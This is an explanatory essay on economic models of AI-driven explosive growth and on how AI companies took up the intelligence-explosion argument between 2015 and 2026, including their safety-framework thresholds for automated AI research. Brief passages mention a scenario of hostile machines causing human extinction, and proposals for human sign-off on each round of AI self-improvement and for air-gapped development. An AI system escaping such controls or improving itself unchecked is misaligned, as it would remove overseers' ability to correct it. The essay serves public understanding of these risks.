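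They found that in American private business, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have improved at theirs. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving work from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. If automation had stopped in 1950, and machines had kept improving only at the tasks they already did, at least 87% of total factor productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost.

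These results are sensitive to ChatGPT's estimates. If the true rate of automation was half the estimated rate, the minimum advantage of machines drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

Jones and Tonetti then considered extreme cases. Software accounts for about 2% of American output, so infinitely productive software would raise output by roughly 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less if σ is 0.3. Infinite productivity in all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise output by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3, but would more than triple it if σ is 0.75. Other models give far larger effects. In the one in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can pass 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks.

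Their simulations of the future include a version of Good's feedback loop, in which automation produces more ideas and those ideas lead to more automation. In the first simulation, AI continues the historical pattern, and growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been with no acceleration.

In the second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth is close to 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. About a month later, Jones gave a figure of 13% for the same scenario. The simulation starts from growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual rate, so it shows what a sharp break with the past might look like and is not a forecast from today's economy. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026)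 predicts faster growth, at least 30% by 2040, because automation could come earlier than Jones allows.

The first simulation is less reassuring in the long run than in its early years. In its central case, the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, and annual growth rises very slowly towards 19%.

Jones and Tonetti also varied how many tasks are eventually automated. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth ultimately falls to a low rate, limited by how fast people improve at those tasks. The three paths are indistinguishable for the first 75 years, so decades of ordinary growth would not show which path the economy was on.

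### Looking for a singularity in the data

In 1965, the year of Good's paper, Herbert Simon predicted that computers would be able to do anything a person can do. Simon was an economist as well as an AI pioneer, but he did not expect productivity growth to speed up greatly. Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize, thought it probably would if computers became that capable. He complained that computer scientists had written about the singularity without explicit economic analysis, and he set out to supply it in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015).

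His answer depends on how easily information can replace other goods or other inputs to production. Consumers may love their iPhones, he wrote, but they cannot eat the electronic output. If substitution is easy, cheap computing takes over the economy and growth accelerates; otherwise, further progress in computing eventually makes no difference.

To show that acceleration was possible, he simulated an economy with a fixed number of workers, capital that improves by 10% a year, and an elasticity of substitution of 1.25 between them. Growth goes "off the charts after about 70 years". Wages also soar, even though almost all income goes to the owners of capital.

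Nordhaus counted growth of more than 20% a year as a singularity. He derived seven signs that one was approaching and checked them against American data.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend a growing share on goods whose prices fall fastest | Between 1929 and 2012, spending shifted slightly the other way | Negative |
| Productivity growth speeds up | It averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014 and slowed slightly | Negative |
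| Capital receives a rising share of national income | The share rose by almost half a percentage point a year after 2000 | Positive |
| Capital goods become cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | Prices fell 1.4% a year in 1960–1990, 1.5% in 1990–2000 and 0.5% in 2000–2012 | Negative |
| The stock of capital grows much faster than output | It grew more slowly than output in all three periods | Negative |
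| Information makes up a rising share of capital | Software, research and other intellectual property went from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Positive |
| Wages rise ever faster | Real pay rose 1.8% a year in 1960–1990, 2.0% in 1990–2000 and 1.1% in 2000–2013 | Negative |

The two positive signs were moving slowly. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital receives about 80% of income. If the trend since 2000 continued, that would not happen until around 2100. The share of information in the capital stock would take more than a century to reach the same level. Nordhaus concluded that "the Singularity is not near", but called this tentative and suggested repeating the tests as new data came in. He published the paper in a journal in 2021 with the same conclusion. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates a similar set of indicators every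 month.

The evidence was less one-sided than the count of five negative tests and two positive ones suggests. The两 positive tests used capital's share of income and information's share of capital, and Nordhaus considered them perhaps the most useful because errors in measuring prices hardly affect them. Projecting these shares in a straight line also fits poorly with a process that is supposed to accelerate. In the forum discussion *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, one participant objected that the method relied on a fairly small amount of short-term data.

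A more serious limitation is that machines do no research in Nordhaus's simulation. As Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* points out, its growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation is constant. His tests can detect information technology spreading through the economy, but an intelligence explosion could begin inside a few AI companies long before it affected national wages or the stock of capital.

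Nordhaus also considered whether official statistics were missing a boom, as Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, had argued. He replied that businesses buy 77% of information technology, so most of its benefits should appear in their measured output. His estimates for the rest, in the 2015 working paper, contain two arithmetic errors. Consumer purchases of information technology were about 2.5% of the economy. If statisticians underestimated productivity growth in those products by 10 percentage points a year, measured total growth would be 0.25 points too low, but the paper gives 0.025. His assumptions about the value of free internet services imply a further 0.11 points a year, but he gives 0.04. The corrected figures add up to about 0.36 points, which is far too little to hide a singularity but more than a quarter of average productivity growth.

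### Forecasts for the next decade

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the best-known cautious forecast in May 2024. He estimated the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect within ten years and multiplied it by the average saving on those tasks. According to Jones and Tonetti, he concluded that AI might add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity, or under 1% over the decade.

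Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices that June and arrived at 0.7 points a year, at least seven times his estimate. The IMF's managing director expects AI to add half a point to annual growth, which lies between the two. Acemoglu's figure is best read as an estimate for the AI of 2024. His method adds up savings on existing tasks, so it could not have predicted an intelligence explosion even if one was coming.

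By September 2026, economists could doubt that growth would surge without also doubting AI progress. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening and expect it to continue. They still think growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and have bet money on a related prediction. They consider 4% to 5% a more reasonable baseline.

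Moll and Imas recommend asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, and only then working out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time requires growth of only 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. The same arithmetic can be used to defend the possibility of a spell of fast growth against the argument about weak links, but Moll and Imas use it to show how much anyone who forecasts such a spell is claiming.

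They also concede that nothing in standard growth theory rules out double-digit growth. A modified textbook model produces a short explosion with innocuous-looking numbers, because machines that replace workers remove the shortage of labour. In their view, five assumptions would all have to hold for this to happen in practice:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People continue to spend heavily on the things that get automated.
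3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.
5. Technology itself grows explosively because AI automates research.

The second assumption is probably the hardest to satisfy. If automated goods take half of all spending and their output grows by 30% a year, while everything else grows by 1%, the economy grows by 15.5%. But as automated goods become cheaper, people may spend more of their income on land, scarce materials or services they want from another person. If the share of automated goods falls to a tenth, the economy grows by only 3.9%, even though their output still grows by 30%. Nordhaus's data on consumer spending suggest a weak tendency in this direction.

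The third assumption reflects an old worry. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* quotes the writer Martin Ford, who argued that an economy built on mass markets must decline once machines take most jobs, because the workers are also the customers. But Nordhaus pointed out that national income equals national output, so the income that workers lost would go to the owners of capital, and governments could tax and redistribute it. Whether they would do so quickly enough to keep demand growing depends as much on politics as on economics.

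Cyber incidents seem less likely to keep growth ordinary. One very destructive attack would lower output once, and growth could then resume. Attacks would have to permanently destroy more than 4% of output every year to keep growth below 10% in an economy that would otherwise grow by 15% a year. Weak links make such losses easier to imagine, though, because damaging a single link can be very costly, as Jones notes.

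The fifth assumption, which brings in Good's argument, may be stricter than necessary. Moll and Imas themselves say that replacing workers with machines can produce a burst of growth by removing labour as a bottleneck. Automated research would matter more for how long the burst lasted. Moll and Imas make no claims about the long run, such as the economy of 2080 or 2100.

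## Economists who took explosive growth seriously

Most economists judged AI against about 150 years of steady American growth. A minority looked back over 10,000 years or more, a period in which growth seems to have sped up enormously, and asked what drove the acceleration and why it stopped. They attributed the acceleration to a feedback loop between people and ideas, which AI might restart.

### People and ideas

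In November 1960 the journal Science published a paper on world population by Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. Biologists usually assume that animals compete harder as their numbers rise, so populations level off. Von Foerster's group argued that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might get better at keeping its members alive. They fitted a curve with this property to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ. The fitted curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026.

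The curve, which Thorstad cites as a warning against extrapolation, stayed fairly close to the actual population for 40 years. It gives about 6.9 billion people for 2000, when there were 6.1 billion, and about 27 billion for 2020, when there were 7.8 billion.

The economist Michael Kremer thought the group had chosen its date "presumably in jest", but he took the pattern seriously. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), he explained it with two assumptions. One is that everybody has the same chance of inventing something, so twice as many people produce twice as many inventions. One person's use of an idea does not stop anyone else from using it, so every invention can benefit the whole society. The other assumption, which comes from Thomas Malthus, is that for most of history better technology made populations larger but not richer, because they grew until incomes fell back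 to their old level.

Together the assumptions imply that

$$\frac{1}{p}\frac{dp}{dt} = \frac{g}{1-\alpha}\,p$$

Here *p* is population, *g* is the research productivity of one person, and 1 − *α* measures how much production depends on land. The left side is the population's growth rate, so doubling the population doubles its growth rate. In the standard equation, which gives the increase in population per unit of time, *p* is therefore raised to the power of 2.

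Kremer's population data go back a million years. By his figures, population grew by less than 0.00073% a year before 10,000 BC, so it took at least 95,000 years to double. The doubling time fell to about 1,900 years between 10,000 BC and the year 1, and to about 950 years between the year 1 and 1600. Over the whole period, annual population growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people.

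He also found a natural experiment. When the ice age ended, around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated several regions that had similar technology. Larger regions held more people, so they should have produced more inventions and ended up more densely populated.

| Region | Land area | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 million km² | 4.85 |
| The Americas | 38 million km² | 0.36 |
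| Mainland Australia | 7.7 million km² | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 68,000 km² | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | about 680 km² | 0 |

The five regions' technology in 1500 ranked in the same order as their land area. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology had nothing to do with population, the chance of this exact order would be 1 in 120. But five regions are a small sample, and they also differed in other ways, including their crops and animals. The model also predicted the order better than the amounts. When Kremer set it to match the Old World, it predicted about a sixth of the Americas' actual population density.

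### A fit to world output

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, who worked at Open Philanthropy, used economic output instead of population because he thought it better indicated a society's capacity to innovate. His series starts in 10,000 BC with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in 1990 prices, and ends in 2019 with economic output of $73.6 trillion.

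He first showed how easily ordinary growth models explode. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it doubles all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The economy can now invest four times as much, so in the next generation it adds 4 units to each input instead of 1, bringing each to 6. Output rises ninefold, to 36. Robert Solow's textbook growth model avoids this explosion by assuming that technology and the workforce grow at rates set outside the model.

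Roodman then added random shocks, since history includes plagues and world wars, and fitted the model to his data. In the simulated futures, output becomes infinite, with a median date of 2047 and a margin of 16 years either way. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson calculates that the same model gives a 50% chance of annual growth of 30% or more by 2043.

In this model, the chance that output never explodes is one in 10⁶⁹. That figure means little, because it holds only if the equation is right, and Roodman's own tests showed that the equation misses important events. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the paths simulated from earlier data, and all four of his output figures since 1990 were unusually low. The model therefore underestimates growth during the Industrial Revolution and overestimates it in recent decades.

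Roodman did not expect infinite output. When he added natural resources that the economy uses up, the simulated explosion turned into a collapse. He concluded that the world economy is unstable over the long run, that some kind of economic explosion will follow if the old pattern continues, and that AI is its most plausible cause.

### Why the acceleration stopped

World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. Kremer's explanation for such a turn was that, as growth accelerates, technology eventually advances faster than people can multiply, so incomes rise, and richer people choose to have fewer children. Previously, more ideas had led to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas. This loop broke when more output stopped leading to more people. Slate Star Codex's *1960*, subtitled "The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled", made the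 argument popular outside economics.

This explanation also fits the evidence that ideas are getting harder to find, because if ideas are harder to find, growth can accelerate only when the number of researchers grows ever faster. Davidson therefore saw no contradiction between a long acceleration in the past and a growth rate that has not risen since 1880.

Machines that do research would restore the link between extra output and more researchers. Extra output once fed more inventors, and it could similarly pay for more of these machines. A factory can also build a computer in far less time than a child takes to grow up.

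### Whether the early data can bear the weight

The history may be less regular than these curves suggest. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He also examined newer archaeological data and found very little support for steady acceleration before modern times. Growth clearly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but a single transition from slow to fast growth fits the evidence at least as well as steady acceleration does.

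Data on economic output offer little independent confirmation. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) found only two serious attempts to estimate long-run world economic growth, and one of them, by the economist Brad DeLong, uses Kremer's population figures.

Kremer had anticipated part of the objection. If historians underestimate a population in one century and get it right in the next, growth between the two looks too fast. Random errors of this kind make small populations appear to grow quickly, so they hide his pattern rather than create it. This argument does not apply to figures that historians guessed, although Kremer argued that the guesses in his main source were based on a different theory of history.

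One participant in the forum discussion of Garfinkel's post agreed that the data for the years 1 to 1500 were too noisy to use, but still preferred continuous acceleration, because a history with separate jumps needs more adjustable numbers and fits the comparatively good data after 1500 badly. Roodman, replying in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, thought Garfinkel had tested too strict a hypothesis. For output to become infinite, the growth rate only has to rise with the size of the economy, not in proportion to it. In Roodman's own fit, each doubling of the economy raises the growth rate by about 46%. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration.

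Garfinkel's criticism removes most of the support for any particular date, such as 2047. It is a much weaker objection to the idea that machines could replace the missing researchers, because that idea depends on how research works today rather than on ancient population figures.

### Hanson's faster modes

Robin Hanson, who later argued with Yudkowsky about "foom", saw economic history as a series of jumps. His June 1998 paper *Is a singularity just around the corner?* described an economy with a slow mode and a fast one. In the slow mode, human impatience limits growth, because people save only if the return compensates them for waiting. In the fast mode, investment is so profitable that only the world's total wealth limits it. He guessed from historical trends that the shift to the fast mode would come in about a century and a half.

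Three months later he told the Extropians' mailing list about a formal model. In *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, Hanson (1998) reported that growth rates could easily rise tenfold or more once machines could substitute for human workers. The machines might be AI programs or human minds uploaded to computers.

In Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, computers are at first expensive and do only the few jobs where they have the largest advantage over people. They make the remaining workers more productive, so wages rise. As computers get cheaper, they eventually take over most jobs. A company that needs another worker can then build one, so the supply of labour grows as fast as the supply of hardware. Hanson warned that wages could then fall as fast as computer prices. With numbers he considered conservative, growth rises from 4.3% a year to around 40%, which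 would double the economy about every two years.

Hanson assumed that technology advances at a rate set outside the model, so the whole jump comes from copying workers and the machines do not have to improve themselves. A reader on the list asked why he had not used a newer kind of model in which the economy produces its own technical progress. Hanson replied that such models allow more variation in growth rates and that economists agreed less about how to build them.

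In 2000 Robin Hanson modeled the history of world output as a series of exponential growth modes, an idea he brought to a wider audience in the 2008 singularity issue of IEEE Spectrum. The human economy doubled roughly every 225,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years once industry spread. Farming thus multiplied the growth rate by about 250, and industry by about 60. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to somewhere between three weeks and three months.

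Two earlier jumps are weak evidence for the size of a third, and the hunting figure comes from the least reliable data. Hanson used the jumps to show that growth had accelerated suddenly and by very large amounts before. His separate model of machine labour gave a reason it might happen again.

When the futurist Anders Sandberg published an overview of singularity models in 2013, mainstream economists had not yet begun to analyse the subject, according to Trammell and Korinek (2023) in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. They add that most of the models in the overview did not explain how AI would fit into standard economics. Hanson's model of machine labour did use standard tools, and Trammell and Korinek later borrowed from it, including the point that rising wages alone could bring full automation. If a machine can do every job at some fixed price, it becomes worth buying once wages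 are high enough, even if the machine never improves.

### Automating goods and automating ideas

The subject entered the mainstream in September 2017, when the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the leading network of American economists, held a conference on AI in Toronto. In one of the conference papers, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones asked whether AI could cause massive increases in growth, "or even a singularity", and under what conditions. Clancy later used their model to defend the expectation of ordinary growth.

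Aghion, Jones and Jones treated AI as the latest stage of automation that began more than 200 years ago, and considered the production of goods and the production of ideas separately. If machines can do all the work of producing goods, growth changes fundamentally, because machines can then build more machines without needing more workers.

Suppose a machine produces half its own value each year, the economy reinvests a fifth of its output, and 5% of machines wear out annually. The stock of machines then grows by 5% a year. If technology doubles what each machine produces, the stock grows by 15% a year, and if output per machine doubles again, by 35%. The growth rate keeps rising as long as technology improves, but it stays finite at every date and may rise slowly. If technology improves by 2% a year, each doubling takes 35 years.

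The automation of ideas can produce a stricter kind of singularity, in which output becomes infinite at a definite date. It does not even require machines to do all the work. In Trammell and Korinek's simplified version of the model, with a fixed number of people,

$$Y \propto A K^{\alpha} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{-\beta} K^{\xi}$$

*Y* is output, *A* is technology and *K* is the stock of machines. The exponents *α* and *ξ* measure how much production and research respond to having more machines, and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth explodes if

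$$\frac{\xi}{1-\alpha} > \beta$$

A 1% improvement in technology raises output by 1%. Some of the extra output goes into new machines, which raise output again. If *α* is one-third, the stock of machines ends up 1.5% larger. The extra machines speed research up by 1.5 times *ξ* percent, while the better technology slows it by *β* percent, because the remaining ideas are harder. Growth accelerates if the speedup is larger than the slowdown.

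More automation of production can therefore make up for less automation of research, and vice versa. With *β* equal to 1 and *α* at one-third, *ξ* must exceed two-thirds. If automation raises *α* to two-thirds, *ξ* needs to exceed only one-third.

These equations assume that people and machines can replace each other fairly easily, with an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1. If the elasticity is lower and some essential tasks always need people, those tasks eventually stop the explosion.

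Aghion and colleagues also built a model in which automating part of research slows growth. Innovators invest because a successful product earns profits until somebody replaces it. If AI speeds up one stage of research, replacements arrive sooner and profits shrink, so fewer companies pay for the other stage.

### What has to be automated

Philip Trammell of Stanford University and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia brought these results into one framework. The NBER issued their review as a working paper in October 2023, and they later updated it. They found that automating production is the more reliable route to very fast growth, while the effects of automating research are less certain and could be either modest or more explosive. This reverses the emphasis of Good's argument, which depends on machines that design better machines.

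Natural resources limit the first route less than one might expect. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which land and other fixed resources receive 5% of income. Today capital receives about a third, and technical progress of 1% a year produces growth of about 1.5% a year once investment has caught up. If machines replaced workers everywhere, capital's share would rise to 95% and the same progress would produce growth of 20% a year, even if research did not speed up.

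In such an economy, workers' share of income falls towards zero. Wages could still rise rapidly, as they do in Nordhaus's simulation, or they could fall, especially if land is scarce or investors move their money from tools that help workers to robots that replace them.

The second route depends on how much technology ultimately improves when research effort rises by 1%. Suppose AI does all the research and better technology increases the number of AI researchers in proportion. The process then keeps growing, as in Yudkowsky's chain reaction, only if a 1% rise in research effort improves technology by more than 1%.

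| Field | Gain in technology from 1% more research | Result of automating research alone |
|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | about 0.33% | The boost fades |
| Whole economy, corrected for the falling average ability of researchers | about 0.6% | The boost fades |
| Computer chips | about 5% | Explosive growth |
| AI software | more than 1% | Explosive growth |

The first figure comes from Bloom and colleagues. The second allows for the possibility that research productivity fell partly because universities and companies hired less able people as they expanded. AI developers would avoid this problem because they can copy their best model as often as they like. The figures for chips and software assume that neither field benefited from progress elsewhere. Chip makers certainly did, so those returns are probably too high.

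Even on the pessimistic figure, automated research could produce a large temporary boost to growth. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if software were as efficient as the human brain. That is roughly the number of human researchers worldwide, and the capacity of those chips has been doubling every ten months. The boost might last long enough for the virtual researchers to work out how to automate production too, which would make the faster growth permanent.

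Several things could prevent this. Some experiments have to be done in sequence, so adding researchers may eventually stop helping. Research may also depend on information that only the wider economy generates, such as what workers learn on the job, in which case even millions of brilliant AI researchers would have to wait for the economy to produce it. Trammell and Korinek give no probabilities, and nobody has measured these limits for research that machines do by themselves.

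### Putting the possibility to the test

Open Philanthropy wanted to know how soon transformative AI might arrive so that it could decide what to fund. Ajeya Cotra, one of its researchers, had defined such AI as AI that would make world output grow by 20% to 30% a year, and put the probability of its arrival by 2100 at about 80%, according to Open Philanthropy. That growth would be roughly ten times the current rate, and many economists would have rejected the estimate for that reason alone.

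In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Tom Davidson, a colleague of Cotra and Roodman, examined whether economists would be right to dismiss explosive growth, with the threshold set at 30% a year. He argued that a loop in which more people produced more ideas, and more ideas supported more people, could explain the long acceleration in growth. The loop broke once richer families had fewer children, which could explain the steady growth of the past 150 years. AI that replaced workers would restore the loop, because companies could add labour by buying computers. Davidson concluded that economics gave no good reason to dismiss explosive growth this century. Open Philanthropy published reviews by outside experts alongside the report, including their disagreements.

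In 2023 Besiroglu, Clancy's opponent in the debate on AI and growth, examined the objections in more detail with his colleague Ege Erdil. They gave three reasons to expect growth about ten times as fast as today's. AI workers would restore the old feedback between output and ideas, their number could grow very quickly, and automating many tasks within a few years would itself produce a burst of output. They judged most of nine counterarguments unlikely to be decisive, and were least sure about regulation, physical bottlenecks and the speed of automation. They thought explosive growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but did not think the evidence justified high confidence.

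Earlier models mostly treat technology as a single quantity. In 2026, Davidson, Basil Halperin, Tom Houlden and Korinek published a model that addresses this weakness by including several research sectors that raise one another's productivity. Better chips can run more AI researchers, who improve the software, and better software lets each chip run still more researchers. Davidson and his co-authors call this a technological feedback loop. The model also includes an economic loop, in which better technology raises output and part of the extra output pays for more chips and laboratories.

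Links between sectors can make growth explosive even when no sector could do so alone. Suppose that AI does all the research on software and chips, that the number of chips is fixed, and that the amount of research depends on the quality of the chips multiplied by the efficiency of the software. In each sector, 1% more research ultimately yields 0.6% better technology. If only the software improved, that 0.6% gain would allow only 0.6% more research, so each round of improvement would be smaller than the last. The same is true of chips. But when both improve, the two gains together allow about 1.2% more research, and growth accelerates. In this case, an explosion occurs exactly when the returns in the two sectors, here 0.6 each, add up to more than 1.

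The economic loop makes the condition easier to meet, because the number of chips can then grow too. Evidence that one sector could not explode by itself therefore does not rule out an explosion. But the links also make the model harder to calibrate. If chips improved partly because of better software, economists who credit the whole improvement to chip research will overestimate the returns to that research and count software's contribution twice.

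### How institutions took it up

For several years, much of the work came from researchers whom philanthropists paid to think about the distant future. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, employed Roodman, Davidson and Cotra. This gave them time for questions that few economics departments would have rewarded, but their employer was already worried about AI and counted AI safety among its funding priorities.

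The research spread to more institutions after the 2017 conference. Trammell did part of the work on his review at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, and Korinek did part of his at the Brookings Institution, a policy research centre in Washington. In September 2025 the NBER held a workshop on the economics of transformative AI, where economists could discuss full automation as a subject in its own right. In 2017 it had been one topic in a broader programme.

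In June 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published a chart showing several possible futures for American income per person. In one, a benign singularity sends income almost straight up. In another, machines turn hostile, humanity goes extinct and income falls to zero. The economists who drew the chart saw little evidence for either and thought it more reasonable to expect AI to add 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for ten years. On 26 July 2025 The Economist asked what would happen to wages, interest rates and share prices if AI made growth explode. By 2026 the Elasticity Institute was calibrating models of whether AI research can speed itself up.

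## How AI companies adopted the argument, 2015 to 2026

The founders of the leading AI companies took up the argument before most economists had heard of it. At first they used it to warn about machines that others might build. Later they made automating AI research their own goal and told investors what reaching it might be worth. These uses need different evidence. A warning is justified if an explosion is merely possible. A research goal makes sense only if the first steps are feasible, and a claim to investors holds only if the company will also get there ahead of its rivals and make money from it.

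### Warnings and private conviction, 2015 to 2022

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that the physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn had helped to found, gathered AI researchers in Puerto Rico. Bostrom, Musk and DeepMind's three founders attended. An open letter issued that month called for research on keeping AI beneficial. The attached research agenda quoted the AAAI panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion and some members' wish for a clearer definition of the term. Musk gave $10 million for the research.

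A few weeks later Sam Altman published two posts on his blog. In *Machine intelligence, part 1* he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought self-improving software might advance slowly and then "all of a sudden go vertical", or that the change might be too gradual to notice. In the second post he called for government regulation. His suggestions included that a person be required to approve each round of self-improvement and that, past a certain point, developers work only on computers with no network connection. He thanked Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, for reading drafts.

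Altman was already thinking privately about building such a machine. He wrote to Musk in May 2015 that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The two men and several others founded OpenAI that December. The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against the company.

The argument shaped OpenAI's policy before OpenAI had a product. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, its research director, wrote to Musk about an essay on "hard takeoff", in which a machine improves too fast for anyone to respond. The essay warned that publishing everything would help an unscrupulous group to build an unsafe machine first. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. In 2017 he and Greg Brockman, another founder, reminded Musk of his fear that Hassabis might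 create an "AGI (artificial general intelligence) dictatorship". This fear was much like Yudkowsky's expectation that one project would leave all the others behind.

OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, was more restrained. It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and did not mention self-improvement. But it promised that if a safety-conscious rival came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help, typically once the rival had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. Such a promise is unusual for a company, and it makes most sense if the final stage of AGI development is short and its outcome hard to reverse.

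The first claims to investors came in 2019, when OpenAI set up a profit-making subsidiary. In its terms, OpenAI advised investors to treat their money as something like a donation, because nobody could be sure "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". That May, Altman told venture capitalists that OpenAI had no idea how it would make money, but planned to build a generally intelligent system and ask it how, a business plan that relied on Good's idea of a machine that would take over the work of invention. Microsoft invested $1 billion two months later, but it also gained a large customer for its computing services, so the investment is weak evidence of what its managers thought of the plan.

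People who already believed the argument also supplied some of the early funding. Open Philanthropy, which later paid for Roodman's and Davidson's work on explosive growth, pledged $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. After Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic, Tallinn led the company's first investment round, which raised $124 million in May 2021.

### Company thresholds and Aschenbrenner's forecast, 2023 to 2024

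ChatGPT's success in late 2022 gave the founders a much larger audience. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), Altman wrote that AGI capable of speeding up its own progress could cause major changes "surprisingly quickly". He thought a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe, and expected that AI developers would need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments. In May he, Brockman and Sutskever proposed an international inspectorate for superintelligence, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. They also suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit the yearly rate of progress.

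Two months later OpenAI made a limited form of AI research automation an official goal. It announced a team to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", a system that would study how to keep AI systems doing what people intend. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then and gave it four years. The plan relied on part of Good's argument, since the automated researcher was supposed to help control machines more intelligent than itself. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after the team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned.

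Anthropic presented itself as the more cautious company, but it made the bolder claim to investors that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might get too far ahead for anyone to catch up, according to fundraising documents TechCrunch obtained in April 2023. In the passage TechCrunch quoted, Anthropic did not explain why the lead would last. Possible reasons are a feedback loop in AI research and the growing cost of training. The prediction had not come true by late 2026, when OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were still close to one another.

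The companies also wrote the argument into their safety frameworks, which list dangerous abilities and commit the developer to precautions if a model acquires them. Three companies treated the automation of AI research as such an ability.

| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | AI can do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | AI dramatically speeds up AI progress, fitting roughly two years' worth into one |
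| Google DeepMind, 2025 | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | AI can replace any Google team that works on improving AI, at about the same cost |
| OpenAI, 2025 | AI helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | AI is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

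Anthropic's higher threshold requires the pace of AI progress to double, while OpenAI's requires a fivefold increase, so one company could announce that it had reached its threshold while the other, with equally good models, announced nothing. Both thresholds are defined by speed, regardless of whether the acceleration sustains itself.

Companies could more easily make commitments tied to the thresholds when their models were far from reaching them. OpenAI's framework requires the company to stop developing a model that reaches the higher level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic had made a broader promise to stop training if its safety measures fell behind, but dropped it in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it would help nobody for Anthropic to stop while competitors kept going. Meta's framework of February 2025 covered cyberattacks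 and chemical and biological weapons, but had no threshold for self-improvement.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's alignment team until the company dismissed him in April 2024, wrote the most widely read case for an intelligence explosion in these years. His 165-page essay *Situational Awareness*, published that June, called it "strikingly plausible" that AI would be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

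Aschenbrenner calculated that better algorithms were making AI about three times as efficient every year, or roughly 100,000 times in a decade. If automated researchers could work through ideas ten times as fast as people, they would make a decade's progress in a year. He expected companies to be able to run the equivalent of at least 100 million of them. A workforce that large could waste much of its effort and still achieve a tenfold speed-up, and he considered several things that might cause such waste, including a shortage of computing power for experiments, tasks that resist automation, and ideas that become harder to find. But the factor of ten was his judgement, not a measurement. If the shortage of computing power limited the speed-up to a factor of two, the same progress would take five years.

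Aschenbrenner addressed the essay mainly to the American government, urging it to protect AI secrets from China and eventually run a national AI project. The essay also served as a pitch to investors for a fund he started based on its forecasts. By August 2025 the fund managed more than $1.5 billion, according to The Wall Street Journal.

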